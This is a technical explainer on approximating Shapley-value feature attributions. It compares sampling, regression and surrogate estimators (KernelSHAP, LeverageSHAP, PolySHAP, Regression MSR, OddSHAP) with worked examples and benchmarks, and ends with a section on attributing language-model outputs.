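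These bounds cover one feature. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) gives a bound that holds for all features at once, which amounts to replacing $\ln(2/\delta)$ with $\ln(2d/\delta)$. For 100 features, this raises the number of orders from 106,000 to 198,000, which takes about 20 million evaluations, compared with about $10^{30}$ for exact computation. The bound has a second term for errors in $v$. If every $v(S)$ may be off by up to 0.02, each marginal contribution, and therefore the score, may be off by up to 0.04, however many orders one draws. This error matters most for conditional Shapley values, where $v$ is usually an approximation.

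Real models tend to need far fewer samples than the worst case. Štrumbelj and Kononenko measured variances for eight kinds of classifier on 23 data sets. The largest variance of any feature was 0.44, on an artificial problem, compared with a theoretical maximum of 1. For most of the real data sets the largest was around 0.2, which would reduce the 65,000 samples to about 13,000. On small artificial data sets, a thousand samples per feature already gave fairly low errors.

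Variances also differ between features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, estimate each feature's variance from a few samples, then give each further sample to the feature whose expected error it would reduce most. This requires sampling features separately, at two calls per sample, so it saves calls only if the variances are very uneven. If only ten of 100 features have any effect, one sample for each of the ten takes 20 calls, while a full order takes about 100.

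### Pairing each order with its reverse

Antithetic sampling draws an order and then also uses its reverse, so that a feature that arrived early in the first arrives late in the second. If one of its two contributions tends to be high when the other is low, their errors partly cancel. For $n$ orders in $n/2$ pairs, the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}(1+\rho),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two contributions in a pair. The estimate remains unbiased because each order is still uniformly random when taken by itself.

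In the example, the three possible pairs give averages of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.5 for feature 1. The correlation within pairs is −0.5, so a standard error of 0.01 takes 100 orders instead of 200. Features 2 and 3 also need only 100 orders, instead of 325.

They gain more because of the interaction of 0.5 between them. In any single order, whichever of the two is added second gets the whole interaction, so averaging an order with its reverse splits it equally, as the Shapley value does. One order and its reverse thus give exact scores for any value function without interactions among three or more features. The remaining noise in the example comes from the three-way interaction of −0.3.

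Reversal can also increase the variance, up to twice that of independent orders. This can happen when a feature contributes a lot if it is added first or last and little in between, because the two contributions in a pair are then similar. It seems uncommon in practice, since reversed orders were the most accurate existing method in Mitchell and colleagues' tests on six tabular data sets. They then extended the method from pairs to sets of $2(d-1)$ orders. Their algorithm draws $d-1$ perpendicular directions at random, adds the opposite of each, and converts every direction into an order by sorting its coordinates. This spreads the orders out, and with larger budgets it reduced the error further on all six data sets.

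### Letting every evaluation count for every feature

Permutation sampling uses each $v(S)$ for at most two features, the last one to arrive and the next. Yet the Shapley formula for feature $i$ contains every coalition, with a plus sign if it includes $i$ and a minus sign if it doesn't. Maximum sample reuse exploits this. It draws $m$ coalitions $S$, each with some known probability $q(S)$, and computes

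$$\hat\phi_i=\frac1m\sum_{S}\frac{v(S)}{q(S)}\,c_i(S),\qquad c_i(S)=\begin{cases}w_{|S|-1}&\text{if } i\in S\\-w_{|S|}&\text{if } i\notin S\end{cases}$$

where $w_k=k!\,(d-k-1)!/d!$ is the weight of a coalition of size $k$ in the Shapley formula. Every evaluation now enters the estimates of all $d$ features. Dividing by $q(S)$ corrects for some coalitions being likelier than others, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

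Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, point out that the variance of maximum sample reuse depends on $v(S)^2$, whereas the variance of permutation sampling depends on squared differences between neighbouring coalitions, which are usually much smaller. If all eight coalitions of the example are equally likely, drawing {1, 2, 3} adds a term of 2.67 to feature 1's average, and drawing {2, 3} adds −2.13. Permutation sampling always evaluates these two coalitions together and records the difference between their values, which is 0.2. With maximum sample reuse, the variance for feature 1 is 1.72, so a standard error of 0.01 takes 17,200 evaluations. Permutation sampling takes about 400 to reach the same standard error.

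Adding 10 to every output changes no marginal contribution, so the Shapley values and the error of permutation sampling stay the same. But the variance of maximum sample reuse rises to 494, and the method needs almost five million evaluations to reach the same precision. Subtracting a constant such as $v(\text{none})$ first would fix this case, and subtracting a good approximation of $v$ would help more generally.

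### Averaging within groups of coalitions

*Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues, 2023) proposes SVARM, an algorithm whose estimates don't change under such shifts. For each feature, it keeps two running averages of $v(S)$, one over sampled coalitions that contain the feature and one over those that don't, and estimates the Shapley value as their difference. It draws coalitions alternately from two distributions, chosen so that both averages have the correct Shapley weights. Adding 10 to every output raises both averages by 10 and leaves the difference unchanged.

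They prove that SVARM is unbiased and that its variance is at most

$$\frac{2H_d}{m-2d}\,(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2),\qquad H_d=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1d,$$

where $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are the variances of $v(S)$ among coalitions with and without the feature. $H_d$ grows very slowly and is only 5.2 for 100 features. The corresponding variance for permutation sampling is about $d\sigma^2/m$, which grows in proportion to $d$ if $\sigma^2$ stays the same.

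But $\sigma^2$ tends to shrink as the number of features grows, because it measures how much one feature's contributions vary, and these tend to get smaller as more features share the output. The variances $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ measure how much the whole output varies. In the benchmark of *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, permutation sampling had lower errors than SVARM on all five tasks with 30 or more features, where the logarithm should have helped SVARM most.

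Stratified SVARM keeps separate averages for each coalition size. Stratified sampling divides a population into groups, called strata, and estimates each group's average separately. It helps when values within a group are similar, and coalitions of the same size often have similar values. If $v$ depended only on the number of features present, a single sample per stratum would give exact scores, however strongly the features interacted. A sampled coalition of 40 features out of 100 updates the size-40 "with" averages of its 40 members and the size-40 "without" averages of the other 60, so every evaluation again contributes to the estimates for all features. The algorithm evaluates all coalitions of size 1, $d-1$ and $d$ instead of sampling them, because there are so few.

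Earlier stratified methods grouped marginal contributions instead of coalition values. In *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling*, Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues give more samples to the strata that vary most, and report average gains of around 30 per cent. Their method needs a stratum for each combination of feature and position, and Mitchell and colleagues say it needs at least $2d^2$ samples, or 20,000 for 100 features. Stratified SVARM can start from 1,141 evaluations, but must store on the order of $d^2$ averages.

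Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, use one formula to describe plain and stratified averages. With enough samples, the error depends on the gap between $v(S)$ and a surrogate, a simpler function that stands in for $v$. For maximum sample reuse, the surrogate is zero, so all of $v(S)$ contributes noise. Averaging within strata is roughly equivalent to first subtracting a typical value for each stratum.

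### Choosing a sampling method

| Method | Unbiased | Exact after counting every coalition once | Scores add up to the right total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling, with or without reversed orders | yes | no | yes |
| Maximum sample reuse | yes | yes | not in general |
| Stratified SVARM | yes | yes, if it never draws a coalition twice | not in general |

When nothing is known about a model, permutation sampling with reversed orders is a sensible default. It has no settings to tune, and the first pair of orders takes only $2d$ evaluations. Stratified SVARM is worth trying when the output depends strongly on how many features are present, as when a classifier's confidence falls steadily as words are removed from a text. Sampling features separately suits someone who needs only a few scores, such as an auditor interested in one protected characteristic. Maximum sample reuse is rarely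 a good choice by itself, but it works well for correcting an estimate that is already close.

Being unbiased matters most to users who average scores over many inputs. Sampling ten orders per input may explain single predictions poorly, but the errors largely cancel in an average over 10,000 inputs, whereas a systematic bias would remain. Errors cancel only when the scores keep their signs. Many reports of a feature's overall importance average the absolute values instead, so noise can inflate the result. For example, if two inputs both have a true score of 0.01 and the estimates are 0.04 and −0.02, the signed estimates average 0.01, but their absolute values average 0.03.

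## How do regression and surrogate models reduce the number of model calls?

Like maximum sample reuse, regression methods use every evaluation of $v$ for all features. But their error depends only on the part of $v(S)$ that a simpler function does not reproduce, which is usually much smaller than $v(S)$.

The simplest such function gives each feature one number and predicts a coalition's value by adding up the numbers of its members:

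$$g(S)=v(\text{none})+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i$$

In 1988 Charnes, Golany and colleagues, in *Extremal principle solutions of games in characteristic function form*, proved a surprising fact about this function. Choose the numbers $\phi_i$ to minimise the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{0<|S|<d}\mu(|S|)\,\bigl[v(S)-g(S)\bigr]^2,\qquad \mu(s)=\frac{1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)},$$

under the constraint that they add up to $v(N)-v(\text{none})$. The result is exactly the Shapley values, whatever $v$ is.

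With three features, all six coalitions in the sum have the same weight, 1/6. The best fit for the running example is:

| Features present | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Best fit $g$ | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Residual $v-g$ | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.20 |

The fit is poor, with an error of 0.2 for the coalition of features 2 and 3, but its coefficients equal the exact scores of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

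The weights make this work. At the minimum, the residuals $r(S)=v(S)-g(S)$ satisfy one equation for each feature $i$:

$$\sum_{S\ni i}\mu(|S|)\,(d-|S|)\,r(S)\;-\sum_{S\not\ni i}\mu(|S|)\,|S|\,r(S)=0$$

Here $\mu(s)(d-s)$ equals $(s-1)!\,(d-s)!/d!$, and $\mu(s)\,s$ equals $s!\,(d-s-1)!/d!$. These are the Shapley formula's weights for a coalition of size $s$ with and without feature $i$. The equation therefore means that every feature has a Shapley value of zero when the residuals are treated as a value function. By linearity, $v$ and $g$ have the same Shapley values, which are the coefficients of $g$.

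### KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP

Fitting $g$ to all coalitions takes as many model evaluations as the Shapley formula. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, fits $g$ to a random sample instead. It evaluates the empty and the full coalition, draws $m$ others with probabilities proportional to $\mu$, and solves the constrained regression on those $m$. If it draws {1}, {2} and {2, 3} in the example, the best fit gives features 1, 2 and 3 attributions of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45. Feature 3's attribution is too high because the sample contains it only together with feature 2.

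KernelSHAP is consistent in the sense that fitting it to all coalitions gives the exact Shapley values. With fewer evaluations, it is slightly biased. Covert and Lee built an unbiased version, but Musco and Witter (2024) point out in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* that it performed worse than the original.

Musco and Witter also noticed that KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities were a heuristic. There is no reason why the weights that define a regression should also be the best probabilities for sampling it. Their own method, LeverageSHAP, draws each coalition in proportion to its leverage score, which measures how strongly a least-squares fit depends on one data point. Computing leverage scores normally requires the whole data table, which has about $2^d$ rows here, but symmetry gives a shortcut. After allowing for the sum constraint, the leverage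 of a coalition of size $s$ is proportional to

$$\mu(s)\,s\,(d-s)=\frac{1}{\binom{d}{s}}.$$

A coalition's leverage is inversely proportional to the number of coalitions of its size, $\binom ds$, so every size $s$ has the same total leverage. LeverageSHAP can therefore pick a size from 1 to $d-1$ uniformly at random, then pick a coalition of that size uniformly at random. In the regression, it weights each squared error by $\mu$ divided by the coalition's sampling probability.

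With 100 features, KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities mean that about 10 per cent of draws are single features, another 10 per cent are coalitions of 99, and only 0.4 per cent are coalitions of 50. LeverageSHAP gives each size about 1 per cent. Since there are only 100 single-feature coalitions, KernelSHAP would soon repeat some of them, but practical versions of both methods avoid such repeats.

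Musco and Witter proved that, for any fixed probability of success, on the order of $d\log d+d/\varepsilon$ evaluations are enough to bring the weighted squared error within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible. This also bounds the error of the scores, but the bound is loose if no linear function fits $v$ well. In their experiments, LeverageSHAP had about half the error of the KernelSHAP implementation in the SHAP package.

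### Pairing each coalition with its complement

Most current implementations that draw a coalition $S$ also evaluate its complement $\bar S$. In the example, the sample {1}, {2}, {2, 3} lacks {1, 3}, the complement of {2}. Adding it changes the estimates from 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45 to 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, which are closer to the exact values. Permutation sampling gave the same three estimates from the order 2, 3, 1 and its reverse, which together visit the same four coalitions.

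For years pairing was a heuristic that worked for no clear reason. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* explains it by splitting $v$ into two parts:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(\bar S)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(\bar S)}{2}$$

The two add up to $v$. The even part is the same for a coalition and its complement, and the odd part changes sign between them. Only the odd part affects the Shapley values. To see this, take a coalition $S$ of size $s$ that contains feature $i$. Its weight in the formula for $i$ is $(s-1)!\,(d-s)!/d!$. Its complement has size $d-s$ and lacks $i$, so its weight is $(d-s)!\,(s-1)!/d!$ with a minus sign. The two weights have the same size, and the formula becomes

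$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(d-|S|)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S)-v(\bar S)\bigr].$$

The even part cancels from every bracket. In the example, the pairs are:

| Pair | $v(S)$ | $v(\bar S)$ | Even part | Odd part of $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} and {2, 3} | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| {2} and {1, 3} | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| {3} and {1, 2} | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.40 | −0.30 |

The scores follow from the last column. If the three scores add up to 1, a linear function gives {1} the value $\phi_1$ and its complement $1-\phi_1$, so its odd part is $\phi_1-\tfrac12$. Setting this equal to −0.15 gives a provisional score of 0.35 for feature 1. The other two pairs give 0.30 for feature 2 and 0.20 for feature 3. These scores add up to 0.85. Because all three pairs have equal weight in the regression, the constraint divides the missing 0.15 equally among the scores. The results are the exact values,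 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the even parts do not affect them.

A linear function has the same even part for every pair, so it can't reproduce the even part of $v$. In an unpaired sample, the even part of $v$ therefore acts as noise in the regression. Paired sampling splits the regression into separate problems for the odd and even parts, and only the odd problem affects the scores.

The drawback of pairing is that $m$ evaluations contain only $m/2$ independent draws. For estimators that average instead of fitting a regression, Li, Yu and Low (2026) derived an exact condition for when pairing helps in *Adalina*. Pairing always reduces the mean squared error if the product $v(S)\,v(\bar S)$ is positive on average. This product equals $v_{\text{even}}(S)^2-v_{\text{odd}}(S)^2$, so pairing helps when the even part, which it removes, is larger than the odd part. Outputs that never change sign,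 such as probabilities, always meet the condition. Log-odds may not, and pairing increased the error in some of the *Adalina* tests with outputs of both signs. No such condition is available for regression, but *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* found paired samples more accurate on every data set in its comparison.

### The Fourier expansion

The odd part of $v$ still has $2^{d-1}$ free values, so a method that wants to go beyond linear functions needs a way to describe it with fewer numbers. The Fourier expansion writes $v$ as a weighted sum of $2^d$ fixed functions, one for each group $T$ of features:

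$$v(S)=\sum_{T}\beta_T\,\chi_T(S),\qquad \chi_T(S)=(-1)^{|S\cap T|}$$

The function $\chi_T$ equals 1 if $S$ contains an even number of the features in $T$, and −1 if it contains an odd number. Its coefficient $\beta_T$ is the average of $v(S)\,\chi_T(S)$ over all coalitions. Replacing $S$ by its complement changes the number of shared features from $|S\cap T|$ to $|T|-|S\cap T|$. If $T$ has an odd number of members, this flips the sign of $\chi_T$, and otherwise it leaves $\chi_T$ unchanged. The groups of odd size therefore make up the odd part of $v$, and only they enter the Shapley values:

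$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\ |T|\text{ odd}}\frac{\beta_T}{|T|}$$

The sign is negative because $\chi_T$ switches from 1 to −1 when the first member of $T$ is added. In the example, the coefficients of the single features are −0.2125, −0.1875 and −0.1375, and the coefficient of all three together is 0.0375. The coefficients of the three pairs do not affect the attributions, so feature 1 gets $-2\,(-0.2125+0.0375/3)=0.40$.

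Interactions between two features still matter. In the example, features 2 and 3 add 0.5 when both are present. The Fourier expansion of "both are present" is $\tfrac14(1-\chi_{\{2\}}-\chi_{\{3\}}+\chi_{\{2,3\}})$. The two single-feature terms give each feature half of the interaction, and the pair term describes only the even remainder.

### PolySHAP adds interaction terms

The linear function $g$ is the simplest useful surrogate for $v$. A richer surrogate can follow $v$ more closely, but it is useful only if its own Shapley values are easy to compute. In *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games*, Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2026) fit surrogates whose interactions involve at most $k$ features. They proved that, for $k$ up to 3, the fit returns exact Shapley values when it includes every coalition and uses the same weights as Charnes and colleagues. They conjectured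 that this holds for every $k$.

Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, proved it for any $k$ and any selection of interaction terms. Their surrogate has a coefficient for each feature and for each selected group $T$. A group's coefficient counts only if all of its features are present. After the fit, each feature receives its own coefficient plus an equal share of the coefficient of every group it belongs to.

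The proof treats a least-squares fit as a perpendicular projection. Projecting a point onto a plane and then onto a line in that plane gives the same result as projecting it directly onto the line. Similarly, fitting a polynomial to $v$ and then a linear function to the polynomial gives the same coefficients as fitting the linear function to $v$ directly. The extra terms therefore never change the answer when every coalition is available, but they help when only a sample is, because they leave less of $v$ unexplained to act as noise.

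Without pairing, surrogates with three-way terms were more accurate than those with two-way terms, which were more accurate than KernelSHAP. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that, with pairing, KernelSHAP returns exactly the same scores as a surrogate with all two-way terms, provided the sample is large enough to determine the surrogate's fit. For 100 features, the surrogate has 4,950 two-way coefficients and needs more than 5,000 model evaluations to estimate them. Paired KernelSHAP doesn't estimate these coefficients and can start from about 100 evaluations.

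This is because, in the Fourier expansion, going from single features to pairs adds only groups of even size. A paired regression handles these separately, and they do not affect the scores. The same holds for going from three-way to four-way terms. Fumagalli and colleagues had observed this in experiments and conjectured a general rule, which *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* proved.

To improve on paired KernelSHAP, a polynomial therefore needs three-way terms, whose number grows from 364 with 14 features to 161,700 with 100. Fumagalli and colleagues tested 15 value functions with 8 to 101 features and got the best results from three-way terms on five tabular tasks with at most 30 features. With 60 or more features, only a small fraction of the terms fit within the budget, and the gains were modest.

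### Regression MSR corrects the surrogate

Decision trees can represent interactions among many features without a separate coefficient for each group, and their Shapley values are easy to compute. But the theorem of Charnes and colleagues does not apply to them. If a tree ensemble fits $v$ imperfectly, its Shapley values are wrong for $v$, and they can stay wrong no matter how many coalitions one evaluates.

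Witter and colleagues solve this with a correction. By linearity, the Shapley values of $v$ are those of the surrogate $f$ plus those of the residual $v-f$. Regression MSR computes the first part exactly and estimates the second by maximum sample reuse (MSR):

1. Draw $m$ coalitions, evaluate $v$ on them, and divide them into ten parts.
2. For each part, fit a surrogate to the other nine parts and compute its exact Shapley values.
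3. Use the part left out to estimate the Shapley values of the residual, and add them to those of the surrogate.
4. Average the ten results.

Suppose the surrogate in the three-feature example is a rough linear function with coefficients 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. The correction for feature 1 averages 0.05, which raises its score from 0.35 to the exact 0.40. The variance of the correction is 0.056, compared with 1.72 for plain maximum sample reuse, because the residuals are much smaller than the values. A standard error of 0.01 therefore takes about 560 further evaluations instead of 17,200.

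Leaving out a part in step 2, known as cross-fitting, makes the method unbiased. A flexible surrogate fits the coalitions it was trained on more closely than the rest. In the extreme case, a tree that has memorised its sample has zero residuals on that sample, so the correction is also zero and the surrogate's errors on other coalitions remain. The coalitions in the part left out had no influence on the surrogate, so their residuals are a fair sample of its errors on coalitions it wasn't trained on.

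With a linear surrogate and no cross-fitting, Regression MSR is the same as LeverageSHAP. The residuals of a weighted linear fit have Shapley values of zero on the sample, so the correction is zero. Cross-fitting removes LeverageSHAP's bias but raised its average error by 17 per cent across eight data sets. Cross-fitting is worthwhile with tree surrogates. Omitting it typically made the error 1.8 times as large in tests of Shapley values and several related measures, although it also cut the running time by a factor of 2.6 to 9.9.

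### OddSHAP selects the terms that matter

OddSHAP, the method that *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* proposes, uses trees for a different purpose. They decide which Fourier terms to include, and a regression then estimates the coefficients:

1. Draw pairs of complementary coalitions, with all sizes equally likely, and evaluate $v$ on them.
2. Fit an ensemble of decision trees to the results. If the budget $m$ is below $10d$, return the trees' own Shapley values and stop.
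3. Otherwise, compute the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest ones that belong to groups of odd size. Keep enough to have one coefficient for every ten evaluations, counting the $d$ single features.
4. Fit the selected terms to the odd part of $v$, with the weights $\mu$ and the sum constraint.
5. Convert the fitted coefficients into Shapley values with the Fourier formula.

With 101 features and 11,126 evaluations, step 3 keeps 1,012 groups, although there are 166,650 possible groups of three features alone. A poor choice of groups makes the estimate noisier, but the regression is still exact once it includes every coalition, because the theorem behind PolySHAP also holds for Fourier terms. Regression MSR needs a separate correction to be exact in that case.

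OddSHAP's accuracy depends on how many terms its regression fits. With 10,000 evaluations and the standard setting of one coefficient per ten evaluations, its squared error was at least 6 times lower than LeverageSHAP's on every task, and 62 times lower on one. With one coefficient per two evaluations, the regression began to fit noise and lost part of this gain.

### A common formula, and a method for limited memory

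The step from KernelSHAP to OddSHAP follows a pattern that Liu and colleagues formalized. Their error formula for plain and stratified averages also covers least-squares fits and surrogate corrections, whether the surrogate is explicit, as in Regression MSR, or implied by the regression, as in KernelSHAP. The formula is already accurate when $m$ is slightly more than proportional to $d$, the range people use in practice.

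Their estimator, EASE, directly minimises the error given by this formula. It uses some of its model calls on a pilot sample, from which it learns a first surrogate and better sampling probabilities. It then draws new coalitions with those probabilities and applies a cross-fitted correction. EASE had lower errors than existing methods in their experiments.

Adalina, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, is for problems with so many features that memory becomes a constraint. It stores only a few numbers per feature, whereas a regression needs a table of coalitions and features. Adalina's surrogate is a single constant, the running average of $v$, which it subtracts from every evaluation. The team tested it with up to 3,072 features. A recent version of unbiased KernelSHAP was sometimes much more accurate for the Shapley value itself, possibly because it subtracts an amount that grows with coalition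 size. Adalina did better on related measures that weight coalition sizes differently.

### How accurate are the methods?

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* compared the main methods on eight tasks with 14 to 101 features, using roughly $100d$ evaluations and 30 predictions per task. Two tasks used neural networks, with DistilBERT judging the sentiment of 14-token film reviews and a vision transformer (ViT) classifying images divided into 16 patches. The other six used tree models on tabular data. The exact Shapley values came from evaluating every coalition for the neural networks and from interventional TreeSHAP for the tree models.

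The table gives mean squared errors for five of the tasks and the average rank over all eight. The first four error columns are in units of $10^{-5}$. Errors cannot be compared across columns because the outputs have different scales.

| Method | Average rank | DistilBERT, $d=14$ | ViT, $d=16$ | Cancer, $d=30$ | NHANES, $d=79$ | Crime, $d=101$ (units of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OddSHAP | 1.50 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.42 | 5.8 | 0.13 |
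| Regression MSR with trees | 2.62 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 30 | 24 | 0.56 |
| LeverageSHAP | 3.25 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 62 | 0.75 |
| PolySHAP, three-way terms | 3.25 | 8.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 | – | – |
| Trees without correction | 5.00 | 36 | 4.6 | 42 | 70 | 5.3 |
| Permutation sampling | 5.62 | 62 | 12 | 11 | 350 | 2.7 |
| Fractional factorial design | 5.75 | 160 | 53 | 0.064 | – | – |
| SVARM | 6.75 | 37 | 5.7 | 350 | 4,000 | 15 |
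| Maximum sample reuse | 7.75 | 75 | 12 | 2,200 | 4,700 | 36 |

PolySHAP and the fractional factorial design have results for only four tasks, so their ranks are less informative. OddSHAP had the lowest error on all four tasks with 60 or more features. Regression MSR was the most accurate method for both neural networks. Its correction reduced the tree surrogate's error on every task, by a factor of about 12 for DistilBERT.

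A fractional factorial design evaluates a fixed set of coalitions, whose number grows with $d^2$, and assumes that groups of five or more features never interact. This assumption nearly holds for the tree models in the benchmark, and on the cancer data the design's error was about one-seventh of OddSHAP's. The neural networks have such interactions, and for DistilBERT the design's error was 35 times OddSHAP's.

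In all the tasks with 30 or more features, the model being explained is a tree model, because exact Shapley values are hard to compute for other models of that size. Tree surrogates are good at imitating trees, as Fumagalli and colleagues note about Regression MSR. OddSHAP's lead on large problems may therefore be smaller for a neural network with 100 inputs, where higher-order interactions are stronger and the trees in step 2 may miss some of them.

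Witter and colleagues ran a similar comparison with $40d$ evaluations on eight tabular data sets. They measured the squared distance between estimated and exact scores, divided by the squared length of the vector of exact scores. The right-hand column takes the square root, which gives the typical distance as a share of that length:

| Method | Mean relative squared error | Typical relative distance |
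|---|---|---|
| Regression MSR with trees | 0.000135 | 1.2% |
| LeverageSHAP | 0.000457 | 2.1% |
| KernelSHAP (SHAP package) | 0.000876 | 3.0% |
| Permutation sampling (SHAP package) | 0.00148 | 3.8% |

Permutation sampling's squared error is 11 times as large as Regression MSR's, KernelSHAP's is 6.5 times as large and LeverageSHAP's is 3.4 times as large. The corresponding distances, which are the square roots of these errors, differ by factors of roughly 3.3, 2.5 and 1.8. All four methods are accurate enough here to identify the most important features, so the differences matter mainly for ranking features with similar scores. For the data sets with fewer than 30 features, the models being explained were neural networks. On one of these data sets, the Adult census data, LeverageSHAP's squared error was about 31 times as large as Regression MSR's, so tree surrogates can also be effective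 when the model isn't a tree.

### Which method suits which budget?

With fewer than about $5d$ evaluations, a linear regression has too few data points per coefficient. Trees do better because they use only the features and interactions that the sample supports. ProxySPEX, which fits trees and keeps their largest Fourier terms, beats KernelSHAP in this range. OddSHAP also uses trees alone below $10d$. Adding Regression MSR's correction at these sample sizes can make the estimates worse, because estimating the residual from so few coalitions adds noise.

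Paired LeverageSHAP is the safest choice from about five to a few tens of evaluations per feature, or from about 500 to a few thousand evaluations for a model with 100 features. It has no surrogate to tune, handles two-way interactions correctly without extra evaluations, and performed consistently across the benchmarks. However, at 40 evaluations per feature, Regression MSR with trees was already ahead on seven of the eight data sets of Witter and colleagues. At 100 or more evaluations per feature (10,000 or more for 100 features), OddSHAP and Regression MSR perform best. OddSHAP is stronger on the larger tabular problems, and Regression MSR is slightly stronger on the two small neural networks. PolySHAP with three-way terms is a good alternative for tabular models with up to about 15 features.

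These comparisons count evaluations of $v$, but the estimators also take time to run. OddSHAP's regression time grows with the cube of the budget $m$, because the number of rows and the number of terms both increase with $m$. For larger budgets, *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* recommends capping the number of terms. OddSHAP remained the most accurate for a given total running time even when an evaluation took only a millisecond. For an even faster model, such as a small network that processes thousands of coalitions at once, LeverageSHAP with a larger sample may give a better result in the same time.

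## How are attributions computed for language models with hundreds of inputs?

The models in the benchmarks above had at most 101 features, while a page of text has several hundred words. A large language model may take a second per call, so permutation sampling with even a single ordering of 400 words can take almost seven minutes. Estimation also requires a value function that returns a number for each coalition, and a language model returns text instead of a number as a classifier does.

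### Turning text into a value function

An analyst has to choose what counts as one feature, what replaces a removed feature, and which number represents the output. In a text, features can be as small as tokens (words or pieces of words that a model processes as single units) or as large as whole documents. Larger units mean fewer features, but a sentence's score doesn't show which of its words mattered. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes removed units from the text, while *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a placeholder token. Deleting whole sentences usually leaves readable text, but removing single words by either method produces text that few people would write.

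For generated text, both teams keep the answer $R$ that the model gave to the full input, and measure how probable this answer remains when only the features in $S$ are present. They use slightly different scales, but both start from the log-probability:

$$v(S)=\log p(R\mid x_S)=\sum_t \log p(r_t\mid x_S,\,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})$$

Here $x_S$ is the reduced input and $r_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer. The model doesn't generate any text, so a single forward pass gives all the terms. However, each prediction also depends on the earlier tokens of the answer. After "Wilhelm Conrad", the model can predict "Röntgen" with little help from a document, so most of the attribution to a document containing the name comes from the first token of the name.

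The ranking of inputs also depends on whether their effects are measured in probability or log-probability. Raising an answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 0.009 to the probability and 2.3 to its logarithm, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 0.3 to the probability and 0.47 to its logarithm. A sentence that causes the first increase would therefore rank above one that causes the second on the log scale, but below it on the probability scale. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested the effect of scale on 120 short questions using Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that uses gradients instead of coalitions. Explaining the same token's logit (its raw score), log-probability or probability gave rankings of the prompt tokens with correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62.

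Nguyen proposes that every attribution for generated text should state five things: the score it explains, what stays fixed, the target output, how the model generates text, and which features can receive credit. The last is easy to overlook because a model's own earlier words are also inputs to its next word. If a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", but its meaning comes from "black". In Nguyen's experiment, the words already generated received 29 per cent of the total attribution and the user's question 25 per cent. The rest went to the system prompt and formatting tokens.

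Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading such scores as an explanation of how the prompt led to the answer. Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and the attribution gives most of the credit to the preceding words of the summary. The source document may still have contributed to the error, because the method could assign credit to the summary itself. To find out which part of the document led to the error, the analyst has to hold the generated words fixed and divide the credit among the document's sentences only. In Nguyen's data, this change replaced about two of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens on average.

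### When the answers are random

When a service does not reveal token probabilities, the model can write a new answer for each coalition, and a program can compare it with the original answer. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) asked GPT-4.1 mini for a diagnosis based on a list of symptoms. Their value function is the cosine similarity between the two answers' embeddings, vectors meant to represent meaning. This measure can miss important differences, because answers such as "probably diabetes" and "probably not diabetes" share most of their words and topic.

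Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same coalition can have a different value on every call, which breaks the efficiency axiom. In the proof that Shapley values have the right total, the value of each intermediate coalition appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and two different random values don't cancel. Naudot and colleagues count symmetry and dummy as satisfied, but only in a conditional sense. For dummy, a symptom scores zero if adding it never changes the observed value, but with random answers the value will usually change even if the model ignores the symptom.

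Storing the first value for each coalition and reusing it restores the axioms and reduces the number of calls from about $d\,2^d$ to $2^d$. However, the axioms then hold only for one random table of values, and another run would produce a different table. It seems more useful to define $v(S)$ as the average over all answers the model might give. This value function satisfies all four axioms, and the randomness becomes estimation error, which shrinks with more answers per coalition. Users who can obtain token probabilities can avoid the randomness by scoring a fixed answer.

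### Refining from documents to words

*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of features by scoring whole documents first, then splitting only the high-scoring documents into sentences and only the high-scoring sentences into words. For ten documents of 20 sentences each, with 20 words per sentence, one order over all 4,000 words takes about 4,000 model calls. If one document and then two of its sentences score high enough to be split, one order at each of the three levels takes about 10, 30 and 70 calls, or about 110 in total.

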